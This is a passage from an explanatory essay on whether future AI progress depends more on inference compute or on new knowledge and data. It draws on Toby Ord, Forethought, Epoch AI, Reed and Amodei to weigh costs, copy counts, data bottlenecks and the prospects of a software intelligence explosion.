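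Many of the papers are also hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told reporters that he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the very specialized questions and suggested that the model had generated them. If so, it can also find new questions, though not necessarily ones that matter to people.

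OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. It claimed to have proved the Kakeya conjecture, a problem about rotating a needle in as little space as possible, for any number of dimensions. It also claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that certain logic puzzles cannot be solved quickly. Two of the computer scientists who proposed the hypothesis in 1999 are helping to check the disproof, according to Inc. Russia. The third claim concerns the mathematical basis of Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe elementary particles. OpenAI has kept that 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists studies it.

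Most of these problems probably needed more thinking, because pure mathematics requires no new observations and everyone had access to the same literature. This is less certain than for Epoch AI's five problems, because OpenAI hasn't released the prompts or the thousands of failures, and nobody has checked how much of each solution already existed. The mathematicians who now have to use the results are short of people with the time and expertise to check and understand them.

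### An enzyme system and a disputed source

Biology is different because the answer may depend on data that don't exist yet. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in giant viruses that infect bacteria. The company's biologists had told Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 AI agents worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20. One agent then noticed a repeating DNA pattern next to the gene for an unusual enzyme.

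If every agent ran for the whole period, they searched for almost 20,000 hours in total, or more than two years of continuous work. According to Anthropic, the data were already available, but no one had thought about them enough to notice the pattern.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently completed a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, disputes that account. He told reporters that his unpublished research contains essentially the same finding and that his team had been sharing its work with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* adds that he first found the enzymes in 2022 and had uploaded drafts of his thesis and a paper about them. He fears Anthropic used those drafts to train later models.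 Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, that its biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

The two findings could match even if Claude didn't use Mestre's work. He says his group had analysed the same 2022 experimental data that Anthropic's agents found, and two careful searches of the same data could easily reach the same result. But if his drafts were in the training data, Claude may have recalled the discovery or known where to look. Searching the training data for distinctive passages from the drafts would help settle this, but only Anthropic could run or permit that search.

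Whatever led to the original discovery, further progress now depends on new data. Anthropic's researchers don't know what the new sequences do, so they can't say whether the system could edit genes. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results interesting but preliminary. Searching the database further might suggest functions for the enzymes, but someone will have to test them in a laboratory.

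### Research that experts rejected

A theorem or an enzyme gives a system a fairly definite target. Much research has no such target, because the researcher must also decide which question to ask and what would count as a good answer. Adamczewski and Bloom note that their own test measures only whether a model can solve problems that someone else chose. They cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds discovering the right intermediate statements much harder than proving them.

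*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on research questions from two unpublished papers about AI. The agents did all the engineering, but in both cases the papers' original authors rejected the agents' research. Since the agents could build and run what they needed, the most likely limit was their judgement about which experiments to do and what the results showed.

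Two papers are too few to show how common the problem is, and people who have already answered a question may be hard to satisfy with a different answer. It is also unclear whether better judgement would come from more thinking or more knowledge. Experienced researchers learn from years of failed projects, most of which they never write up, so a model trained on published papers would miss most of those lessons. An agent working on a theorem can keep trying until Lean accepts its proof, but no program could have checked whether these agents' research was good.

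## Forecasts if thinking is the limit: cost, copies and access

For three of the five Erdős problems that Astra solved, every successful attempt cost more than $300. If superhuman results usually need long thinking, someone has to pay for it again with each new problem. The first superhuman systems would then be expensive to run, and a company's chips could work on relatively few problems at once. People who could afford more thinking would also get better answers from the same model. These predictions are weaker if developers can use long thinking to train later models that reach the same answers quickly.

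### Adding training and thinking together

Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay by Toby Ord, explores what would change if companies put most of their additional compute into thinking. Ord wrote it after news reports that pretraining far beyond the scale of GPT-4 had brought only modest gains, possibly because companies were running out of good text. He measures both inputs in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and combines them with a rule of thumb:

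Effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of thinking

Ten times more thinking is therefore worth about 5 times more pretraining (10^0.7 ≈ 5), and 100 times more is worth about 25 times.

The rule draws on Jones's Hex experiments, which alone would give a multiplier of about 0.85, and on a 2023 review by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces the review's estimates, which depend heavily on how easy the answers are to check. When answers are easy to check, repeated attempts can replace up to 1,000 times more training, but this takes a million times more thinking. When answers are hard to check, repeated attempts can replace only up to about 10 times more training, which takes 28 times more thinking.

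Ord's rule poses a problem for laws that identify powerful models by their training compute. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, used 10²⁶. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations falls below both. But under Ord's rule, 10,000 times more thinking would make it equivalent to a model trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above both thresholds. Regulators could count thinking as well, but then whether the law applied to a model would depend on how someone used it.

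That example needs 10,000 times as much thinking, which the review found useful only when answers are easy to check. Ord acknowledges that many methods stop helping well before that point. He notes that OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini on a puzzle test, but these were different models, so some of o3's advantage came from better training.

### Thinking for customers or for training

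In Ord's first scenario, companies spend the extra thinking on customers' tasks. Each tenfold increase in thinking could raise the running cost by up to ten times, so human-level AI might for a while cost more than the people it could replace. Forecasters had generally expected the first human-level systems to cost much less than human workers, which would let their owners use the profits to rent more chips and run more copies. While the systems remained more expensive than workers, safety researchers could study them, and governments could see them demonstrated before they changed the economy.

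Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would matter less in this scenario because users would have to pay for the thinking themselves. Stealing a company's model would also matter less, because the thief would avoid the cost of training but still need many chips to use the model at scale. Ord also expects more room for small companies, since serving each additional customer would no longer be cheap for the largest ones.

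In his second scenario, companies use long thinking internally to train better models. A reasoning model could write and check many proofs and programs, which would become training text for the next model. More ambitiously, a company could repeatedly distil a model's long thinking into its successor, as AlphaGo Zero did with search. If this worked for language models, the final model could give superhuman answers after very little thinking.

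| | Thinking mainly for customers | Thinking mainly for training |
|---|---|---|
| First human-level systems | Expensive, with few copies | Potentially cheap, with many copies soon after training |
| Open or stolen weights | Less useful without many chips | More useful, because they contain the results of the thinking |
| Training-compute thresholds | Can miss models that think for a long time | Count the compute, but may not require oversight before release |

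The entry on weights in the last column extends Ord's reasoning. He suggests that this scenario's most important consequence may be that AI able to transform society arrives sooner. It could also arrive with little warning, because a company could make rapid progress internally while the public saw only older models.

Ord expects a mixture of the two and does not claim that the training cycle will work. The cycle might stop helping after a few rounds, or each new model might have to be much larger to learn what the last one worked out. It works best with a reliable check on each result, which is available in Go and formal proofs but not in much other research.

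### How many AI workers the same chips can run

Suppose a company's chips can run a million AI workers, each doing as much in a day as one person. The company then develops a model that can do harder work but needs ten times as much thinking per task. The same chips can now support the equivalent of 100,000 workers, either as 100,000 copies at the original speed or as a million that each take ten times as long. The slower option may be the only one if each step of the reasoning depends on the one before.

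Falling costs then increase the number of copies again, but on chips the company already owns, the number grows more slowly than prices fall. Some of the 5- to 10-fold yearly fall in price that Epoch AI estimated comes from cheaper new chips and smaller profit margins, which don't make an old chip do more work. *The Price of Progress*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, attributes a factor of about 3 per year to better models and software.

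| Years later | Same chips, 3 times more efficient each year | Same budget, costs fall 5 times each year | Same budget, costs fall 10 times each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 300,000 | 500,000 | 1 million |
| 2 | 900,000 | 2.5 million | 10 million |

On these assumptions, the company gets back to a million workers in one to just over two years. But if its best model needs another tenfold increase in thinking every year, the company never gets back to a million workers at the frontier. The number stays at 100,000 if costs also fall tenfold each year, because the two changes cancel out, and it keeps shrinking if costs fall more slowly.

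The world's stock of chips is also growing. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while the chips' raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. If the 4.6-fold growth reflects only more and better hardware, and models and software also become 3 times more efficient each year, total capacity grows about 14 times a year. At that rate, it would take less than 11 months to make up for a tenfold increase in thinking.

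The AI workforce could be very large even if each task takes much more thinking than expected. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, predicts that a leading company will be able to run about a million superintelligent copies by the end of 2027, using 6% of its compute. Each would think 50 times as fast as a person, so together they would do as much thinking as 50 million people. If each task needed ten times as much thinking as the forecast assumes, the copies would still do the work of 5 million people.

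Ord says that a model with 100 times more thinking could do only 1% as many tasks at once as a model improved by pretraining. This overstates the gap if the number of chips is fixed, because more pretraining usually produces a larger model, which needs more computing power to run. By his own rule, 100 times more thinking is worth 25 times more pretraining. The standard recipe divides that increase equally between the model's size and the amount of text, so the model becomes 5 times larger and the same chips can run only a fifth as many copies. The long-thinking model could therefore do 5% as many tasks at once as the larger model.

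The number of tasks also determines whether long thinking is expensive overall. In an appendix, Ord approximates a model's lifetime compute, leaving out the later stages of training, as:

Total compute ≈ N × D + N × d × I

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, d is the number of answers the model gives and I is the number of tokens per answer. With roughly 10¹³ training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer, the model must give more than 10 billion answers before answering uses more compute than pretraining. With a million tokens per answer, the threshold is 10 million answers. But a company with a single question could let the model write trillions of tokens without increasing total compute much.

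Expensive thinking should therefore delay the automation of ordinary jobs more than it delays discoveries, because an employer has to pay for thinking on every task, while a proof or a drug design has to be found only once. OpenAI could reportedly spend $15 million on the Navier–Stokes problem, but hardly any employer would pay that for a routine task.

### What has happened to prices

Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of running a model on a whole test by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the lowest available price per token. This accounts for models that cost less per token but use more tokens. They estimated how quickly the cost of achieving a given score fell between April 2024 and November 2025, using models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

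| Test | Yearly fall in cost | 90% confidence interval | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 | 13 |

The interval for software extends below 1, so those data don't rule out an increase in cost. Within GPQA Diamond, the cost of reaching the highest range of scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, compared with 1.7 for the lowest. In an earlier Epoch AI estimate based on the price per token, the cost fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. That estimate did not account for the longer answers that newer models write.

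Over the same period, the cost of running the highest-scoring model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. If running the best model on a test costs $1,000 today and both trends continue, the same score will cost $100 to $200 in a year, and running the new best model will cost $3,000 to $18,000. The estimate of this increase is uncertain because it is based on only five to seven record-setting models per test.

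Higher spending accounted for some of the progress in scores. When Gundlach and colleagues held cost constant, scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast. Holding cost constant made much less difference in mathematics and software. Ord's comparison of two Claude models gave the opposite ranking, with longer answers contributing most in mathematics. Both results can be right, because the cost of a test depends on the model's size and token price as well as the length of its answers.

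Prices per token seem to have fallen more slowly in 2025 and 2026. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that the prices of individual models fell by about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. That figure misses most of the improvement, because a company usually offers a better model at a similar price instead of cutting the price of the old one. When Zhu adjusted for ability, measured by test scores, prices fell by about 40% a year (95% confidence interval 10% to 59%), although the adjusted prices didn't fall between January and July 2026.

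A 40% annual fall is a drop by a factor of only 1.7. Zhu's index covers the whole market, while Gundlach and colleagues followed the models that offered the most for the money. But even the price of the cheapest model above a fixed level of ability fell by only 37% a year at one level and 57% at another in Zhu's data. The cost per task may still have fallen faster, because some newer models need far fewer tokens to get the same result.

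Zhu's data can't settle that question. The first version of the paper, published in August 2026, included a result for the price per completed task, but Zhu withdrew that result in November. The revised estimates range from a fall of 38% a year to a rise of 120%, and all of them are compatible with no change. The data are limited because Artificial Analysis counted each model's tokens only once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply those counts to earlier months. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price was falling by a factor of 13 a year. Zhu's figures for completed tasks cover only 14 of the 87 models behind that estimate, so they neither support nor contradict it.

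We can't use any of these trends to predict when a new ability will first appear. METR (2026), a research group that measures AI abilities, points out that the cost of reaching a score is finite only if the model can reach it. So we can't infer what the first solution to a much harder problem will cost from a steep fall in the price of solving ordinary mathematics problems.

Lower prices don't necessarily mean lower bills either. IMD (2026), a business school, gives an example in which the price of a unit of AI work falls from $1 to 10 cents, but a job that needed one unit now needs 50, so it costs $5 instead of $1. Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months, after 5,000 of its engineers began using a coding agent.

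### What a larger budget buys

Ord predicted that thinking would end the period when rich and poor users got much the same AI. By early 2025, OpenAI was already charging ten times as much for access to the version that thought longest. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a test of long computer tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved the most tasks but cost $838 per solved task, while the Chinese model Hunyuan hy4 cost $19. This 44-fold difference isn't necessarily a premium for the same work, because Astra may have solved harder tasks that hy4 could not do at any price.

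The advantage of a larger budget depends on the task. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) tested an agent on five coding tasks. On four of them, the agent almost always succeeded whatever the effort setting, so a richer user would have gained little by paying for more. On the fifth, when it received only the original description of the fault, it succeeded 47% of the time at low effort and 99% at high effort. With more structured instructions, it succeeded 99.6% of the time, so better information could evidently replace some of the thinking.

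Any advantage that money buys may also be brief. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) finds that on most tests of professional and multi-step work, the cheapest current models match the best ones from three months earlier. A three-month lead doesn't matter for most office work, but it could decide who finds a weakness in a rival's software first.

### Why developers might spend similar amounts on training and use

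A developer can train a model for longer so that it needs less thinking to reach the same performance. In the analysis that reproduces Villalobos and Atkinson's estimates, Epoch AI argues that this tradeoff should keep the total compute used for training roughly equal to the total used for running models. Suppose ten times more training lets a model reach the same performance with a tenth of the thinking. A company that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for customers could instead use 10 for each, reducing its total from 101 units to 20.

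More generally, suppose that increasing training by β orders of magnitude saves α orders of magnitude of thinking. If the company spends T on training and U on use, a small increase in training costs an amount proportional to βT and saves an amount proportional to αU. The total is lowest when these are equal, which gives:

Share of compute for training = α / (α + β)

Under Ord's rule, α is 1 and β is 0.7, so training should get 59% of the compute. Jones's exchange rate from Hex gives 54%. Training would get ten times as much compute as inference, or the reverse, only if the exchange rate were extremely lopsided.

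Spending data from 2025 fit this well. Epoch AI used company projections reported that December to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and about $2.7 billion on serving customers, so training got 60% of the combined amount. The close match is probably a coincidence. The $4.1 billion appears to include research experiments as well as training for finished models, and a company that expects rapid growth will train for next year's customers as well as this year's. Some training compute also goes to thinking, because models write large numbers of answers during reinforcement learning. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, but that figure doesn't separate training from serving customers.

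Model training and customer use also compete for the same chips. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic schedules training around the hours when customers use its models most. This gives such a company a strong reason to train models that need less thinking, because the chips it frees can serve other customers or train the next model.

Epoch AI says the most likely way for its argument to fail is that developers run out of ways to substitute training for thinking. In Ord's first scenario, for example, pretraining has stopped helping because there isn't enough good text. A company then can't reduce its customers' bills by pretraining more, and the cost of thinking keeps growing as customers attempt harder problems.

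## Forecasts if knowledge is the limit: data, experiments and learning

If AI systems fall short mainly because they lack knowledge, companies can't fix that just by buying more chips. They need information that nobody has recorded in a usable form, so they have to watch people work, run experiments or have AI systems figure it out. How soon AI becomes superhuman in each field then depends on how fast companies get this information. Forecasters disagree about how much of it AI systems could produce inside a data centre, and about how little outside data an AI system that learns better would need.

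### How a system could produce its own knowledge

Cotton-Barratt describes two loops through which an AI system could improve itself. One of them, the knowledge loop, has four steps:

1. The system thinks about a problem, using what it already knows.
2. It has a new idea, or it acts and observes what happens.
3. The result joins its stock of knowledge, as a record it can consult or through further training.
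4. It starts the next problem with better knowledge, so its immediate answers improve and its reasoning may improve too.

AlphaZero's self-play was a loop of this kind. Occasionally a system finds a better way of thinking, such as a more efficient search method. Adopting it improves every later round, which creates the other loop. Cotton-Barratt expects such findings to be rarer, because a system might have to build on new knowledge for many rounds before it fundamentally improved its algorithms.

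Older writing about an intelligence explosion focused on systems that improve their own thinking. Cotton-Barratt considers it quite plausible that the knowledge loop alone could transform the world, even if no system reasoned far better than people do. In that loop, large numbers of AI researchers would work out many new things, and later systems would start from those results. Even a system that reasoned much better would depend on stored knowledge, because it would waste most of its effort if it had to work everything out again each time.

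In March 2025, he judged that language models were on the verge of completing the knowledge loop. Companies already trained models on reasoning that other models had written, but the models weren't producing new knowledge of much use to civilization. He blamed a lack of clear feedback and the huge range of ideas a model might try. Events since suggest that feedback was the bigger obstacle. The range of possible proofs is also enormous, yet AI systems have produced many new results in mathematics, where a program can check the answer. In AI research, where no program can judge whether a study is worthwhile, experts rejected both projects that agents attempted for Kirgis and colleagues.

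Cotton-Barratt also asks where automated researchers will store what they learn. They could publish it, or a company could keep it in private records or only in a model's weights, which is where AlphaZero's understanding of chess was stored. If knowledge is the scarce input, whoever controls those findings has an advantage that rivals can't remove by renting more computers.

### Accumulated content or better algorithms?

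Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about a similar question in 2008 on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias. They disagreed about whether one AI project could suddenly pull far ahead of everyone else.

Hanson thought that ability comes mostly from a large stock of accumulated content. In Overcoming Bias' *Debating Yudkowsky*, he attributes the farming and industrial revolutions to better ways of spreading innovations, much as Henrich and Muthukrishna later credited accumulated culture for human success. He also cites Doug Lenat, who built Eurisko, an early program that could revise its own rules of thumb. Lenat concluded from it that the main obstacle to AI was "not architecture but mental content", because a system that knows more can learn faster. He then started Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the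 two men's predictions, Hanson expected developers of serious AI projects to want to import Cyc's knowledge.

On Hanson's view, progress should be gradual and widely shared, since no single project could collect enough content. Yudkowsky expected the decisive gains to come from better algorithms, which a small team might find suddenly and which could then learn the content for themselves. In 2017, he cited AlphaGo Zero as evidence. According to MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Go programs went in two years from never having come close to beating a professional to playing far better than any human, with a simpler design. No program improved its own code in the process. Hanson replied by asking how much a Go program could show about the complexity of general intelligence.

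Language models support part of Yudkowsky's view and part of Hanson's. Developers used a fairly simple general algorithm that absorbs knowledge from text instead of importing Cyc's hand-written facts, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. But that text is an enormous collection of human knowledge, and nobody has built a system with comparable general abilities by starting from nothing, as AlphaGo Zero did in Go. Hanson was right that content matters but wrong about how AI systems would get it. It is still unknown whether algorithms can quickly produce or gather the next body of knowledge after they have absorbed what people wrote down.

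### Forethought's case that missing data won't stop an acceleration

In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates because AI systems improve AI software, without more hardware. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) dates its start to the point when an AI company would make as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. Humans and AI systems together might then supply ten times as much research labour as the humans alone, because each would do what it does best. If labour accounts for half of research progress and computing for the rest, software would improve about three times as fast (10^0.5 ≈ 3).

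Forethought distinguishes between the quantity of data, its quality and its coverage, meaning whether the data includes a given skill at all. It is less concerned about quantity than about the other two, because better software can achieve the same ability with less computation and less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in each experiment.

The best training data today come from human experts or from things they have built. For example, companies pay former investment bankers to build financial models step by step, and turn real software into practice tasks. Forethought calls the quality of this material the human-quality ceiling. To exceed it, AI systems have to create better examples than any that exist, perhaps by thinking about each one for a long time. They can do this, because people can already set and check tasks they couldn't solve themselves, but it is harder than collecting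 what experts already know.

The coverage problem arises when AI systems invent new methods. Today's models learned about the transformer from the original paper and from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs. A method that an AI system invented last week has no such tutorials, answers or programs. Models that learn poorly from a few examples would therefore understand the new method less well than the transformer, and could fall back below human level at AI research. Forethought calls this the paradigm tax. A company can address the problem by generating a lot of varied material about each new method, or by developing models that need fewer examples to learn.

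Forethought concludes that these obstacles will slow an explosion but won't stop it from accelerating, because each makes every stage harder by about the same proportion. In Forethought's example, going from human-level to somewhat superhuman AI would take 4 months without the obstacles, and going from there to superintelligence would take 1 month. If everything takes 50% longer, the steps take 6 months and 1.5 months, and the second is still four times as fast as the first. Forethought would be surprised if the obstacles more than doubled the length of the explosion.

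### What happens if the handicap grows

The arithmetic is right for a constant handicap, but Forethought doesn't measure the handicap at any stage. The table starts from an invented explosion in which each step takes half as long as the one before. In the last two columns, the handicap starts at 1.5 and grows at every step.

| Step | No handicap (months) | Everything takes 1.5 times as long | Handicap grows 1.5 times per step | Handicap grows 3 times per step |
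|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 18 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 6.8 | 27 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.5 | 5.1 | 40.5 |
| Total | 15 | 22.5 | 32.8 | 97.5 |

Progress still accelerates if the handicap grows by half at each step, but it slows if the handicap triples. Suppose that without a handicap each step would take a fraction s of the previous step's time, and that the handicap grows by a factor h per step. Each step then takes s × h times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates only while s × h is less than 1. Here s is 0.5, so the handicap must grow by a factor of less than 2 per step. In Forethought's own example s is 0.25, so the handicap can grow almost fourfold per step.

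Forethought's conclusion therefore doesn't need the handicap to be exactly the same at every stage, and it can hold even under some kinds of steady growth. Suppose each new generation has to learn all the methods invented since people stopped writing the textbooks, so the extra work grows by a fixed amount each time. If the handicap goes from 1.5 to 2, 2.5 and 3, the four steps take 12, 8, 5 and 3 months.

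A handicap that multiplies is more serious. Such a handicap could arise if each improvement in data quality needed several times as much thinking as the last, as each doubling of task length did in Greenblatt's example. Checking might also get harder as AI systems moved further beyond what people could evaluate. Even so, *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can speed up while each improvement takes more effort, provided that the researchers' numbers grow and their methods improve faster than the difficulty increases.

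The handicap could also be smaller than Forethought thinks. In many fields, the quality of training data has been approaching the human ceiling for some time. If AI progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the ceiling probably matters little. Once models can learn a new method from a few examples, the paradigm tax disappears.

The weaker part of the argument is its premise that progress would accelerate if data were plentiful. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) found evidence that feedback could outweigh diminishing returns. But Forethought concedes that some software improvements work better in larger training runs, which would not be possible in an explosion without new hardware. It says that if holding training compute fixed would halve the speed of software progress, this could very plausibly prevent an acceleration. Forethought counts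 that as a shortage of computing power, so the report's conclusion about data does not cover it.

A reader of Forethought's newsletter raised another difficulty, which is that good research judgement has to keep up with a changing field, and a slow learner can't. An explosion might therefore be impossible until AI systems learn about as efficiently as people, yet Forethought relies on the explosion to produce such systems. Forethought's answer to a related objection is that human researchers would keep doing the work for which data are scarce. That helps at the start, but if this work includes judging which new ideas are promising, the pace of human judgement would limit the explosion.

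### Learning from less data

A learner is more sample-efficient if it needs less data to acquire a skill. Forethought estimates that language models train on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* compares the roughly 20 hours of practice a teenager needs to learn to drive with the far greater amount Waymo's cars needed. This comparison somewhat overstates the teenager's sample efficiency, because the teenager has already spent years learning how objects and people move.

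Models are also weak at continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring skills after training ends. A new employee improves over months on the job, while a model normally starts each task with the same weights and whatever notes it can read. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that human-level AI was about a decade away, partly for this reason. Patel expects companies to need "mind-stretching amounts" of step-by-step records of experts at work in every field. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice tasks for AI developers, told Transformer that the work depends heavily on scarce human expertise and that rushing it would "just produce slop".

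Forethought replies that a learning algorithm can transfer to new fields even when the skills it teaches do not. AlphaZero's training method, for example, worked for both chess and Go. Researchers developed the transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and robots. The human brain evolved long before mathematics, yet people can learn it. An automated researcher could therefore develop a more efficient learner on digital tasks, test it on very different digital tasks and a few real ones, and keep the versions that transferred best.

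Forethought suggests several ways to get such a learner, including new training algorithms, synthetic data and better in-context learning, in which a model learns from material in its current session without changing its weights. GPT-6 Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games quickly, which is an encouraging sign for in-context learning. Karpathy was speaking almost a year before that test, so his description of models' weaknesses is partly out of date. But winning those games didn't require Astra to build up expertise over months.

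We can't infer from past trends how soon training itself will need less data. Models have become much cheaper to train to a given level, but Tom Reed, a former researcher at GovAI, argues that most of that gain came from better data. Forethought, which disagrees with him about most of the forecast, accepts that data may explain a large part of the gain and says it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of training has improved.

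### Skills that no one has recorded

Reed (2026) makes a stronger objection in *The Goodhart Singularity*. He says the relevant data don't exist at all for most kinds of work, so even a learner that needs a thousandth as much data would have nothing to learn from.

Software is the exception, because programmers leave behind the code itself. In most other jobs, the written record consists of descriptions and advice. Reed likens learning from it to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He says that Claude writes compellingly about strategy in the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it. He suggests that for most other tasks, AI systems are where they would be in programming if the internet had never existed.

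Reed thinks simulated practice won't supply the missing knowledge, because an AI system that doesn't understand a task can't tell whether its simulation is right. Even in software, he reports, human maintainers would reject almost half of the repairs that an automatic grader accepted on one well-known test. He adds that some information doesn't exist until people act. For example, nobody can look up how customers will respond to a product that no one has sold, and the customers may not know either. A company that optimized its models inside a data centre would keep raising its scores on its own tests without a matching improvement in useful work.

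Reed is probably right that AI needs some real-world data, because some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, can't be deduced. But a new employee often starts without any record of how to do the job and learns by doing it. If the data are missing, AI systems would likewise have to start work before they could master it, and how long they then took would depend on how efficiently they learn. Reed's answer is that nobody can develop a good general learner without a varied set of real problems to test it on. Forethought thinks digital tasks are varied enough to reveal most of the learner's faults. No experiment has settled this, because no one has yet built such a learner.

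They also differ over how fast companies could collect the missing data. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI systems would get over 300 years of experience in each job. Reed told Transformer that the first round of recordings wouldn't work and that developers would need time to learn how to use such data. He expects these delays to add several years to the process.

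Parallel recordings also can't replace long ones. Three hundred years of experience collected in four months contain no information about what happens in the fifth month after a decision. Such data is enough for learning work with quick results, such as bookkeeping, but not for learning which research programmes or company strategies succeed over ten years.

The owners of the data may also refuse to share them. Forethought gives the example of three companies that supply bread, butter and cheese and earn $1 a year each. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry's profits rise from $3 to $9, enough for $3 each. If only two sell, profits are $5, but the third company can claim $4 of that because its data are still scarce, leaving the two sellers to share $1, less than they earned before. Each company would rather be the one that holds out, so a deal that could benefit everyone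 may never happen.

Forethought thinks companies will find ways around this, such as training an AI system on one firm's data to work only for that firm. It guesses that in competitive industries, AI systems would learn to do most work within a year of the explosion. Reed expects AI systems' abilities to spread through the economy field by field, as fast as companies put them to work and learn from the results. If so, organizations that own useful records would have more power than they realize, and AI companies might even enter their industries to get the data. Governments that watched only for rapid progress inside laboratories would miss the progress made in these other industries.

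### What Amodei thinks intelligence can't speed up

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects very fast progress but accepts much of the case for outside limits. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) lists five things that restrict what extra intelligence can achieve:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells grow and machines run at a certain rate, and some experiments have to follow others.
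- Some questions need data that don't exist. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few results from accelerators to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- People impose constraints, including laws, clinical trials and their own reluctance to change.
- Physical laws set limits that no one can get around.

Only the first two are about acquiring knowledge. Chaos would limit the predictions of even a system that knew the relevant laws perfectly, and a regulator can delay a drug that everyone already knows to be safe. So if AI isn't transforming medicine quickly, the reason may not be that the systems lack knowledge.

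Amodei uses the same physics example as Kevin Kelly's *Thinkism* but draws a more optimistic conclusion. He thinks these limits will hold intelligence back heavily at first, but that AI systems will gradually find ways around many of them, for instance by designing better experiments. He forecasts that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. That is about ten times the usual speed, but much slower than the overnight breakthroughs Kelly was mocking.

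The gain from more intelligence would vary widely within biology. It could help at once with existing data, as in the search that found the new enzyme system, but new laboratory work would still take time. Transformer gives the extreme example of a drug to slow ageing, where researchers might have to wait 60 years to learn whether it worked. A reliable early sign of ageing in the blood would shorten that wait, but researchers would first have to show that it predicts how long people live.

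### Are today's feedback loops strong enough?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to calculate whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration. By this they mean that progress would keep speeding up even if companies stopped adding researchers and chips. Their test multiplies three quantities:

Return to research × effect of AI ability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI ability > 1

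The return to research compares how fast algorithms improve with how fast research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have been tripling each year, which makes the return 1. To measure how much better algorithms raise AI ability, they use Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. Tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 7 points to that index, which gives a value of 6.5 in their units. The effect of AI ability on research effort therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to increase effective research effort by more than about 15%.

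A year's progress in algorithms adds about 7 points. Seven increases of 15% multiply research effort by nearly three, which is about how much companies have had to increase it each year to keep algorithms improving at the same rate. If AI supplied all of that increase, progress would continue at the same rate without further hiring or new chips, and if it supplied more, progress would accelerate.

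To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that Claude gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of this period. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is 9% per point, well below the 15% threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold increase.

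The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say, because it rests on the engineers' own impressions. Engineering is also only part of AI research, which needs experiments too. The survey was about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the calculation combines one model's benefit with another's score.

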